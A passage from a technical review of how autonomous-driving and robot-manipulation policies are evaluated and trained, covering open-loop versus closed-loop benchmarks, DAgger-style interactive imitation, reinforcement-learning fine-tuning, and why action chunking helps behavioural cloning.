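The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90. Of the 28 pairs of planners, 25 came in the same order on both tests. SafeDrive did worse on Bench2Drive than two planners with lower NAVSIM scores, and DriveSuprim came first on NAVSIM but second on Bench2Drive.

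Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, and the collision score was the weakest of the four that Wang and colleagues compared, at 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions. With so little variation in the scores, the low correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant.

Eight planners are too few for precise estimates. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall score, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. These intervals overlap so much that progress may not be a better predictor than collisions. The planners also differ in their sensors and networks. A planner's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run, and the pairs that changed places differed by only six to nine points.

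Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which they say brings penalties for slow driving, but their own data don't support this well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also state that the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately instead of subtracting points for it. SafeDrive beat both planners on every part of the NAVSIM score that varied, so no reweighting of those parts could have predicted its lower rank.

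For comparison, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score across seven planners, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. A negative correlation means that planners with lower errors tended to drive better, but both values are too weak for L2 error to rank planners reliably.

### Comparing versions of one planner

Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints of their planner, iPad, each a copy of the network saved at a different point in training. They scored each checkpoint on Bench2Drive recordings with a measure like NAVSIM's, then let it drive the routes in closed loop.

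| Open-loop measure | Better when | Correlation with closed-loop driving | Checkpoints that did better on this measure tended to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Higher | Positive | Better |
| Progress | Higher | Positive | Better |
| L2 error | Lower | Negative | Better |
| Collision avoidance | Higher | Negative | Worse |
| Time to collision | Higher | Negative | Worse |
| Comfort | Higher | Negative | Worse |

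L2 error and collision avoidance both correlated negatively with closed-loop scores. That is the desired result for L2 error, where lower is better, but it means that checkpoints with better collision-avoidance scores tended to do worse in closed loop. Guo and colleagues suggest that collision avoidance was misleading because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Comfort may have been misleading because Bench2Drive's hazards often require sudden braking. Checkpoints of one planner have much in common, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 separate planners would.

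L2 error may be more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different designs. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 report from the self-driving company Waymo found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but it did not hold between families.

The same difficulty arises when engineers test part of a driving system on its own. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict where other road users will go. They connected each network to two planners and ran 50 difficult nuPlan scenes. One planner used only the most likely prediction, while the other planned for several.

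Shrinking a network called MTR by 86% made its open-loop predictions slightly worse. But the more careful planner had a driving score of 0.85 and collided in 2% of scenes when it used the small network, compared with 0.82 and 8% when it used the original. Those rates represent only one collision against four, so the small network may not be safer, but the larger one's extra accuracy brought no visible benefit.

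The choice of planner mattered more. With the simpler planner, the car collided in 12% of scenes even when it received the other vehicles' actual recorded movements, compared with 2% for the more careful planner. The simpler planner also did badly with networks whose predictions changed a lot from one moment to the next. Standard prediction tests don't measure these changes because they use only one prediction per scene.

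### Limits of closed-loop simulation

Closed-loop scores have errors of their own. On nuPlan, a car following the human driver's recorded path scored 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. Dauner and colleagues attribute some of the lost points to the controller, which occasionally lets the car drift off the path. The score probably drops further with reactive traffic because the human was responding to vehicles that now behave differently.

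Neither kind of simulated traffic is realistic. Replayed vehicles do not react to the tested car and may drive into it, while nuPlan's reactive vehicles stay strictly in the centre of their lanes and are too passive. Objects can also appear suddenly in front of a car that travels faster than the human driver did in the recording.

nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of everything around them, so it doesn't test whether they can interpret camera images. CARLA does, but its images differ from real ones. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a newer simulator, AlpaSim, that uses neural networks to produce photorealistic sensor data. More realistic images do not make the simulated drivers more realistic.

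Closed-loop scores also depend on the scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt scored 73.9 under Bench2Drive's own rules but 65.9 under a stricter version that penalises slow driving. Different closed-loop measures can also give inconsistent results. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the average share of each trip completed and the distance driven between violations was only 0.44.

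Most of these tests are also short. If the risk of failure stayed constant over time, a planner that passes 99% of 15-second tests would complete only about 30% of half-hour drives. The real figure should be higher because ordinary driving is easier than the scenes chosen for tests, but short tests can't show how much higher.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
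|---|---|---|
| Distance from a recorded path | How closely a planner imitates a human in the situations that human met | Whether a different path was safe, or whether the planner can recover from its own errors |
| Simulated consequences of one plan, as in NAVSIM | Whether a plan based on real sensor data would avoid collisions, stay on the road and make progress for a few seconds | How other drivers would respond, or what happens after several plans in a row |
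| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the planner completes routes and recovers from its own errors in that simulator | How it would do with real sensors, real drivers and rare events the simulator leaves out |

Open-loop tests are a reasonable way to narrow down many versions of one planner, especially if the recordings include situations away from the expert's path. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim that a planner drives well with at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive simulator. The recordings provide real sensor data, and the simulator shows how the planner handles situations its own actions create.

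## Training on the system's own mistakes

A driving policy can match its recordings closely and still leave the road, because the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples by letting the policy drive and asking the expert what to do wherever it ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

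1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't spend all its time in states a better one would never reach.

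Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A linear model steered the kart using a small image of the screen. Each round of training added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. Training on more of the human's own laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because those laps were too similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

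In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it had no example to copy, and stood there until time ran out. DAgger's player got stuck in the same positions during training and learned to escape them. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, it travelled an average of about 3,000 units in stages roughly 4,250 units long.

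The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a program identified a word's letters in order and used its prediction for each letter to help identify the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A wrong prediction changes only a small part of the next input, which still includes the image of the next letter.

### When DAgger beats copying

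Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's extra cost over H steps is then at most uεH.

To see why, suppose the policy controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. When t = 0 the expert controls the whole run, and when t = H the policy does. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, in a state the policy reached, and the expert still controls every step after it. This change adds at most u, and only when the policy and the expert disagree on that action, so all H changes together add at most uεH.

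The limit is low when u is small, a condition called recoverability. The robot on the ledge shows what this means for 100 steps and an error rate of 1%:

| Beside the ledge | u | Limit with DAgger | Limit with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ditch with a ladder the expert can climb in a few steps | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Ditch with no way out | up to 100 | 100 | 100 |

DAgger improves the limit only in the middle row, where the expert knows how to recover from a mistake but the demonstrations don't show it. In the first row, a copied policy can carry on after a mistake without DAgger, and in the last row even the expert can't recover.

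Copying's error rate applies to the states the expert visits, while DAgger's applies to the states the policy itself visits, which may be harder. If DAgger's rate were 4% instead of 1%, its limit in the middle row would be 20, still far below 100. But a policy that can't learn both normal driving and recovery may lose the advantage.

In theory, the loop works because each round retrains on all the data. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a new test of the current policy in the states it reaches. Over many rounds, the average error approaches that of the best single policy for all the collected states, so at least one policy in the series must do about that well in its own states. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which suits linear models but not neural network weights.

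Recoverability also affects how much data a learner needs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, compare known results for tasks with a finite number of states. To reach the same shortfall, cloning needs about H/u times as many expert runs as DAgger, or about 20 times as many for the ladder. DAgger's advantage disappears if u is as large as H, which is consistent with the worst-case result of Rajaraman and colleagues.

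Liu and colleagues point out that recoverability often fails where mistakes are dangerous. In their method, AdapMen, a teacher takes over whenever the learner's next action would cost more than a threshold p. The extra cost is at most pH + δεH², where δ is the share of steps that need a takeover and ε is the learner's remaining error rate in those states. With H = 100, ε = 1%, p = 0.01 and δ = 2%, the extra cost is at most 3. The method doesn't require recoverability, but mistakes above the threshold must be rare, and the teacher needs some estimate of what each action would cost.

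### What the variants ask of the expert

Human experts find DAgger's labelling awkward. Someone who holds a steering wheel while the policy drives gets no response from the car, and people rely on that response to steer well. If control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to lag and the person may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then steers back to safety without interruption, and only this recovery goes into the training data.

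Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions and received about 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger and cloning and had fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the policy controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse.

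*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) leaves the expert in charge throughout but adds random noise to the expert's commands. The expert has to correct for the noise, so the demonstrations include recoveries. DART sets the noise to resemble the current policy's errors. If the policy tends to push a gripper sideways, for example, most of the noise is sideways too, and the demonstrations cover the states that the policy is likely to reach.

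Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object. On average, it performed 62% better than with ordinary cloning. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. DART assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of people. A later analysis by Zhang and colleagues explains why noisy demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially.

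Synthetic errors need no extra work from the expert. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for plain cloning to handle complex situations. They altered recorded drives so that the car was out of position and had to return to the route. In some altered drives the car collided with something or left the road, so they added training penalties for these events instead of only training the policy to copy the path. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. But engineers have to invent the errors, and a policy may make others that they didn't think of.

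People can also demonstrate recoveries deliberately. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules to a person who takes over from a failing robot. First, the person moves the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current part of the task. Second, the episode ends there, because the later parts would start from a state that the person helped to create. Under HG-DAgger, people mostly continued the task from wherever the robot was, which meant teaching it a new skill for each unfamiliar state.

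A robot that can back up and try again needs much less accuracy. Suppose each attempt at a sub-task succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot gets back to a familiar position after 90% of its failures. It will eventually complete the sub-task with probability 0.6/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 94%. It will complete five sub-tasks in a row 72% of the time, compared with 8% if every failure is final. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a robot that fails with a particular shirt may well fail with it again.

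Ordinary demonstrations rarely show such recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot data set, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in only 3.7% of episodes. With five hours of data collected under their RaC rules, a two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recoveries. On the same robot, the RaC data were at least twice as efficient as full demonstrations and did better than HG-DAgger.

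Policies from later rounds of RaC made more recoveries and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to a language model that does better when it reasons for longer. But each round also gave the policies more training, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra recoveries.

| Method | Who controls the system during data collection | What the expert provides |
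|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The policy, sometimes the expert | The right action in every state reached |
| HG-DAgger | The policy, until the expert takes over | Attention, and a recovery when needed |
| DART | The expert, with added noise | Full demonstrations, with corrections |
| ChauffeurNet | The expert | Ordinary demonstrations only |
| RaC | The policy, until the expert takes over | A return to a familiar state, then a correction |

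### Learning from success and failure

All these methods still teach the policy to copy somebody. Reinforcement learning needs only a judgement of how an attempt turned out, so a robot can practise without being shown the right action. But it is difficult to work out which actions were responsible for the outcome. In *π∗0.6* (2025), which announces a model of the same name, the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a robot that can't fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle earlier. Training should discourage that grasp, even though the failure appears only later.

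The accompanying paper, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes a method called RECAP. It starts with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that receives camera images and written instructions. The robot attempts a task many times, with a person sometimes taking over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. If an action improves this prediction by more than a set amount, the program labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy then trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. In operation it always receives the label "positive", which steers it towards the better actions.

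Amin and colleagues compared the result with the same model after training on demonstrations for each task. On espresso making and a varied laundry task, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The size of the espresso gain is unclear. Halving the failure rate to below 10% would imply an earlier success rate above 80%, but the announcement states that success more than doubled, which would put the earlier rate below 50%.

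The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% overall. For box assembly, they made 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Practice can also remove a particular mistake even if nobody demonstrates the solution. In a test with one awkwardly placed shirt, the original policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

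Later systems need less practice because they change less of the policy. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large model fixed and trains a small network to adjust the large model's proposed actions. A penalty keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals. The small network takes over only for the hardest part of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. It chooses ten actions at a time, so it makes 25 to 100 decisions in that period instead of 250 to 1,000. With fewer decisions, it is easier to tell which ones led to success.

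Xu and colleagues also compared their method with DAgger on plugging in an Ethernet cable. The two had similar success rates, but the robot trained with DAgger was slower because it had learned to move at human speed. With reinforcement learning, half of the robot's insertions were faster than any in the demonstrations. The robot learned to press and wiggle the plug, which no demonstrator had done.

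The robot succeeded less often when it performed the whole task than when it started just before the hard part. The earlier steps left the tools in more varied positions, and small differences made the final step harder. Practice on one step therefore has to cover the states that earlier steps produce.

Three more systems improved on imitation in other ways. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model to train a robot's policy. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a language model chooses which tasks a robot should practise and judges whether the robot has succeeded. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) trains a language-model agent that controls a simulated robot.

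| Study | Tasks | Success after imitation | Success after practice | Source of new experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Driving in a screw | 20% | 65% | 400–1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four tasks on a real robot | 43.4% | 75.1% | World-model feedback |
| *Find Something You Can't Do* | Eight tasks on a real robot | 55% | 71.9% | 456 attempts in a representative six-hour run |
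| *RoboHarness-RL* | LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks | 57.8% | 73.3% | Practice in simulation |

The methods can't be ranked because their tasks differ too much. An average gain can also hide new failures. *RoboHarness-RL* compared its agent before and after practice on the same 800 starting situations. Practice turned 155 of the earlier failures (46%) into successes, but it also turned 31 of the earlier successes (7%) into failures. On another set of 50 tasks, success rose on 19 and fell on nine. An engineer who needs a particular task to keep working would have to retest it after each update.

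### Driving policies and language models

A driving policy can practise in a simulator, which detects collisions without a human judge. In 2022, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo used more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving to train a policy that combined imitation with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Compared with imitation alone, this reduced failures by over 38% in the most difficult situations, but imitation already did well in the easy ones. In 2025, Hao Gao and colleagues trained a camera-based policy called RAD in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, keeping an imitation loss so that the car would still drive like a person. RAD collided about a third as often as policies trained only by imitation.

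As with world models trained on their own predictions, recorded drives can provide labels for states the policy reaches itself, if it doesn't stray far from the recorded path. In a method Zhejun Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, a model of road users' behaviour picks several likely next movements, and the program carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded path. The model then learns to move from there to the next recorded position. After this training, a model with 7 million parameters simulated traffic more realistically than a 102-million-parameter model from the same family.

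The same problem occurs when language models learn to correct themselves. A model can train on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, but those wrong answers may not resemble the mistakes it makes later. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own first and second attempts. Training starts by improving the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The next stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

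Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems and tested on 500 others. The model received no hint about whether its first answer was right.

| | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers made right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers made wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

The last two rows are shares of all problems. Before training, asking the model to reconsider lowered its score by 11.2 percentage points; after training, it raised the score by 4.4. Nearly all of that change came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, since the share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. With training on recorded corrections instead, second attempts scored only 1.8 points higher than first ones.

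Rewarding only the final answer can also encourage self-correction. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in early 2025, the model began to re-examine its reasoning without having been given examples. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though the gain reflects all improvements in its reasoning, not just self-correction.

### Labour, safety and the need for interaction

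Interactive training can require a lot of expert work. DAgger needed about 20,000 labels for 20 laps of the racing game, and a person has to supply new ones after every round. Takeovers and deliberate recoveries reduce this work, and reinforcement learning replaces most labels with a single judgement per attempt. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to reset the scene, judge results and step in when something goes wrong. *Find Something You Can't Do* automates choosing tasks and judging results, but its longest uninterrupted stretch in the six-hour run was 48 minutes.

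A policy has to make mistakes to learn from them, and those mistakes can damage equipment or hurt people. DART avoids much of this risk by leaving the expert in control. Human takeover helps only if the person can recognise danger and react in time, so Kelly and colleagues advise against their method where that isn't possible. Robots can also practise in batches, without changing the policy after every action. *Physical AI* notes that this lets engineers test each new version before using it to collect more data. It also notes that a world model can screen out actions likely to cause a collision, but can't replace independent safety systems.

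The corrections may be inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on what they remember as well as what they see, so an expert may choose different actions in the same state. A network that averages two good corrections can produce a bad one. For example, if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average steers into it. Policies that can represent several different actions avoid this averaging. RaC's fixed procedure makes the corrections more uniform. RECAP uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and relies on practice for speed and finer details, but it labels every human correction as "positive", so it can learn bad actions from poor ones.

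Some theory suggests that interaction isn't needed. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can keep error from growing with the horizon, and that querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case under their conditions. Laskey and colleagues similarly conclude that noise offers no benefit if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Real policies often don't meet one of these conditions. In the racing game, for example, DAgger eventually found a linear policy that never fell, so a suitable policy existed, but more of the human's laps didn't help cloning find it.

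On the shirt task, Hu and colleagues kept the network and the training loss the same and changed only the data. The robot learned more per hour from recoveries than from further clean demonstrations. This doesn't establish their broader claim that the limits of imitation from clean demonstrations are "fundamental", because enough clean demonstrations might eventually reach the same success rate. Few laboratories could collect enough data to find out, since the task takes 89 hours of recording to reach 75% success.

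## Executing several actions before looking again

Cloned policies usually succeed more often when they execute several actions at a time than when they check the cameras at every step, even though a robot that carries out a chunk of actions without new images can't correct a slip until the chunk ends. Zeng and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since the best robots that use reinforcement learning or MPC replan as fast as they can.

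Two systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made the practice popular in 2023. ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, trained a network to predict a sequence of actions by regression. Diffusion Policy generated the sequence by gradually removing noise. Nearly every large robot policy since then has predicted and executed chunks of actions, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Some leading systems act for half a second to a second on one observation.

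When the number of predicted actions is fixed, success usually rises and then falls as the robot executes more of them before looking again. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot trained on human demonstrations picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. It did best when it executed six of the 15 predicted actions, which took 0.6 seconds. With longer execution, it often missed the socket or failed to react when the table top slid away. These failures explain why success falls when the robot executes too many actions, but not why it is also low when the robot executes very few.

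On a real robot, chunks give the network time to compute. They also reduce the number of joins between separately predicted movements, where the motion can jerk. But chunks also help in simulators that pause while the network computes, so there must be other reasons they work.

### Fewer decisions

The usual explanation is that chunks leave fewer chances for errors to compound. A 300-step task needs 300 decisions if the robot executes one action at a time, but only 30 with chunks of ten.

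Executing actions in chunks means fewer decisions, but it helps only if it also makes the actions more accurate or limits the damage from an error. Suppose a task takes 300 actions, each action is right 99.9% of the time, and any wrong action makes the task fail. The robot then completes 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, of its tasks. If it executes the actions in chunks of ten, each chunk is right 99.0% of the time, and all 30 chunks succeed 74% of the time too.

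Executing actions in chunks, without looking again in between, can limit compounding errors because the later actions in a chunk don't react to drift that the earlier ones caused, as in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues on stable systems. Two studies from August 2026 tested how much of the benefit of chunking comes from reduced compounding, and both found other causes as well.

### Experts who remember more than the policy

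An expert is Markovian if each action depends only on the current state. People are non-Markovian because their actions also depend on the past. They pause to line things up, remember what they have just tried and follow plans that the cameras don't record. Most cloned policies receive only the last one or two camera frames.

Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for ten identical frames, waiting after each of the first nine and moving after the tenth. A policy that sees one frame at a time can learn only that waiting is right 90% of the time. If it waits with 90% probability at each frame, it has a 41% chance of moving within the first five frames and a 12% chance of still waiting after 20. If it always picks the most common action, it never moves. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions just before the pause can include the whole pause and the movement after it.

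More data doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, an expert starts at a random point in a corridor of 1,000 positions, picks a direction at random and keeps walking, so it always reaches an end within 1,000 steps. A policy trained to imitate the expert gets only its current position as input, not the direction it was moving. Near the right-hand end it mostly heads right, as the expert usually did there, but in the middle it keeps changing direction. Even with unlimited demonstrations, it reaches an end within 1,000 steps in only about 86% of runs.

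To test whether this matters in practice, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program to do the table-leg task. The program chose each action from the current and previous states, and the policy they trained on its demonstrations also saw two frames. They made a second version with hidden habits like a person's. It waited for up to 16 steps before moving on, aimed at slightly shifted targets and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. They collected 200 demonstrations from each version and another 200 from a person.

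The policy trained on the plain program did best when it executed one action at a time, and its success fell almost steadily as it executed more. Adding the hidden habits brought back the inverted U. In three other tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores), success also followed an inverted U for policies trained on human demonstrations, while policies trained on Markovian experts did best at or near one action.

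The comparison between the two programs is the strongest evidence, because people differ from programs in many ways besides memory, but it covers only one task. The failures also fit the explanation. When the robot executed only a few actions at a time, it hovered over the table leg and repeated its alignment without ever gripping. In the kitchen, it headed for the light switch, then swerved towards a knob and collided with something. A robot that executes ten actions at a time can't get stuck in a loop of fewer than ten steps, because it doesn't choose again until it has passed the point where the loop would restart.

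### Testing the role of compounding errors

If chunks helped mainly by limiting compounding errors, other remedies for those errors should help most when the policy executes few actions before looking again, and the curve should peak closer to one action. Zeng and colleagues tried three such remedies on the table-leg task.

The first was more data. With 100 demonstrations from the plain program, the policy did best when it executed four actions before looking again, even though the expert had no hidden memory. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, executing fewer actions worked only slightly better than executing more.

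The second was HG-DAgger, in which the expert corrects the policy when it goes wrong. The researchers ran three rounds of 40 corrections each, separately for each of five execution lengths. The peak moved slightly for the plain program and not noticeably for the one with hidden habits. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and poor screwing. They didn't stop the robot from waiting or repeating itself, probably because they contained the same hidden habits.

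Adding noise to the expert's actions raised success at some settings but didn't clearly change where success peaked. Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a clean test, because noise can also make the expert's intentions harder to infer.

These results suggest that compounding errors matter most when data are scarce. But the results come from a single task, and other tasks may need more than 200 demonstrations before the effect becomes small.

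### Giving the policy a longer memory

If short memory causes the problem, giving the policy more past frames should reduce the need for chunks. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, a policy given two frames did best when it executed six actions at a time, while a policy given 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two actions.

Zeng and colleagues then used 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits. The best long-memory policies succeeded 93.2% of the time while executing fewer than four actions at a time, and the best two-frame policy succeeded 90.6% of the time while executing six. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that memory can replace long chunks, but weak evidence that it works better. With only 200 of these demonstrations, the long-memory policies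 still did worse when they executed fewer than four actions at a time.

They also tested a real two-armed robot on two delicate tasks, shaking exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions executed | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
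| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 89%, so any single comparison is weak evidence. Policies that saw two frames did best when executing eight actions, while those that saw eight frames did best with two. This reversal is more convincing than any single comparison because it appears in both tasks.

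When the policy executed only a few actions before looking again, it did worse with twelve frames of history than with eight. A longer history gives the policy more possible inputs, so it needs more data to learn which parts matter.

### Acting on old observations

The fifth action in a chunk depends on an observation that is four steps old. To test whether the age of the observation matters by itself, Lazzati and colleagues built delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy and never fixes a sequence of actions in advance.

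The test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The same networks, trained to predict 20 actions, succeeded 68.9% of the time when the robot executed one action per observation and 89.2% when it executed chunks of ten. With a delay of five steps, they reached 94.0%. So on this benchmark, the gain requires neither fewer decisions nor commitment to a sequence.

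Old observations help partly because of human habits. A demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps (about half a second) earlier. If people acted only on the current state, an older observation couldn't be more informative than the current one. In one task, the demonstrator paused between reaching a drawer handle and pulling it. The single-step policy's prediction error rose sharply at that moment, while the delayed policy's did not.

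But hidden memory didn't predict where chunks would help. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a delay improved prediction and how much chunks improved success. Average prediction error may be too crude a measure, since a brief pause barely affects it but can make a run fail. Still, chunks helped considerably on several tasks where the delay hardly improved prediction.

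They therefore also analysed how a policy reacts to its own drift. Suppose the robot is a distance e from the expert's path, and the system neither enlarges nor shrinks this deviation. A policy might react with an action that is wrong by another e, on top of its usual error ε. Ignoring ε, a single-step policy can then double the deviation at every step, so the deviation can grow on the order of 2ᴴ over H steps.

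Suppose the deviation is e at the start of a chunk of k actions. Every action in the chunk depends on that initial deviation and can add at most e, so the deviation is at most (k + 1)e by the end of the chunk. Over H/k chunks, it grows by a factor of at most order (k + 1)^(H/k).

| Chunk length for a 100-step task | Worst-case growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | about 2,600 |

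These are worst-case limits, and real robots usually do far better. A delayed policy has the same limit because it also reacts to an earlier, usually smaller deviation. In both cases, the policy must accurately predict the expert's later actions from an old observation.

### Several predictions of the same action

Delays weren't enough on Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks. Each task had 200 human demonstrations, and the policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images.

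| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Chunks with five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call implicit ensembling. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. These predictions are based on different observations, and their errors are partly different. Executing a chunk uses each kind of prediction in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one.

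One experiment tested this by picking a new delay at random at every step. Random delays performed nearly as well as chunks on all four Robomimic tasks, falling about three points short on Square and Tool Hang. Using five separately trained networks outperformed ordinary chunks on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Transport.

Other results complicate the explanation. Averaging the predictions made at different times gave a success rate of only 42.2% on Tool Hang, even though ensembles usually work by averaging out errors. With five networks and chunks of ten actions, picking a network at random did better than averaging on Tool Hang (87% against 75%) but worse on Transport (23% against 42%). Random choice may help in some tasks by keeping the robot from repeating the same wrong reaction.

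Lazzati and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a carrot in a bowl, take bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. They used 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per method. The single-step policy did poorly. A fixed delay did better but didn't generally match chunks, while random delays matched or beat chunks.

These experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, although treating five actions as one greatly improved the delayed policies. People seem to adjust visually guided movements only two to ten times a second, so several neighbouring actions in a fast recording may belong to one human decision, which would make it more important to keep them together.

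### Where the accounts conflict

Both August studies find that people's hidden memory makes single-step policies worse and that compounding errors also contribute. Both also find that more data reduces the advantage of chunks. On Libero-90, the gap between chunks and single actions fell from 39 percentage points with ten demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50.

Lazzati and colleagues say that policies that remember a long history typically perform very poorly, but Zeng and colleagues got their best results from them. The amount of data probably explains much of this difference. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations for each Libero task, whereas most of Zeng and colleagues' experiments used at least 200. Lazzati and colleagues also doubt that memory alone would reduce compounding errors or provide the ensemble effect.

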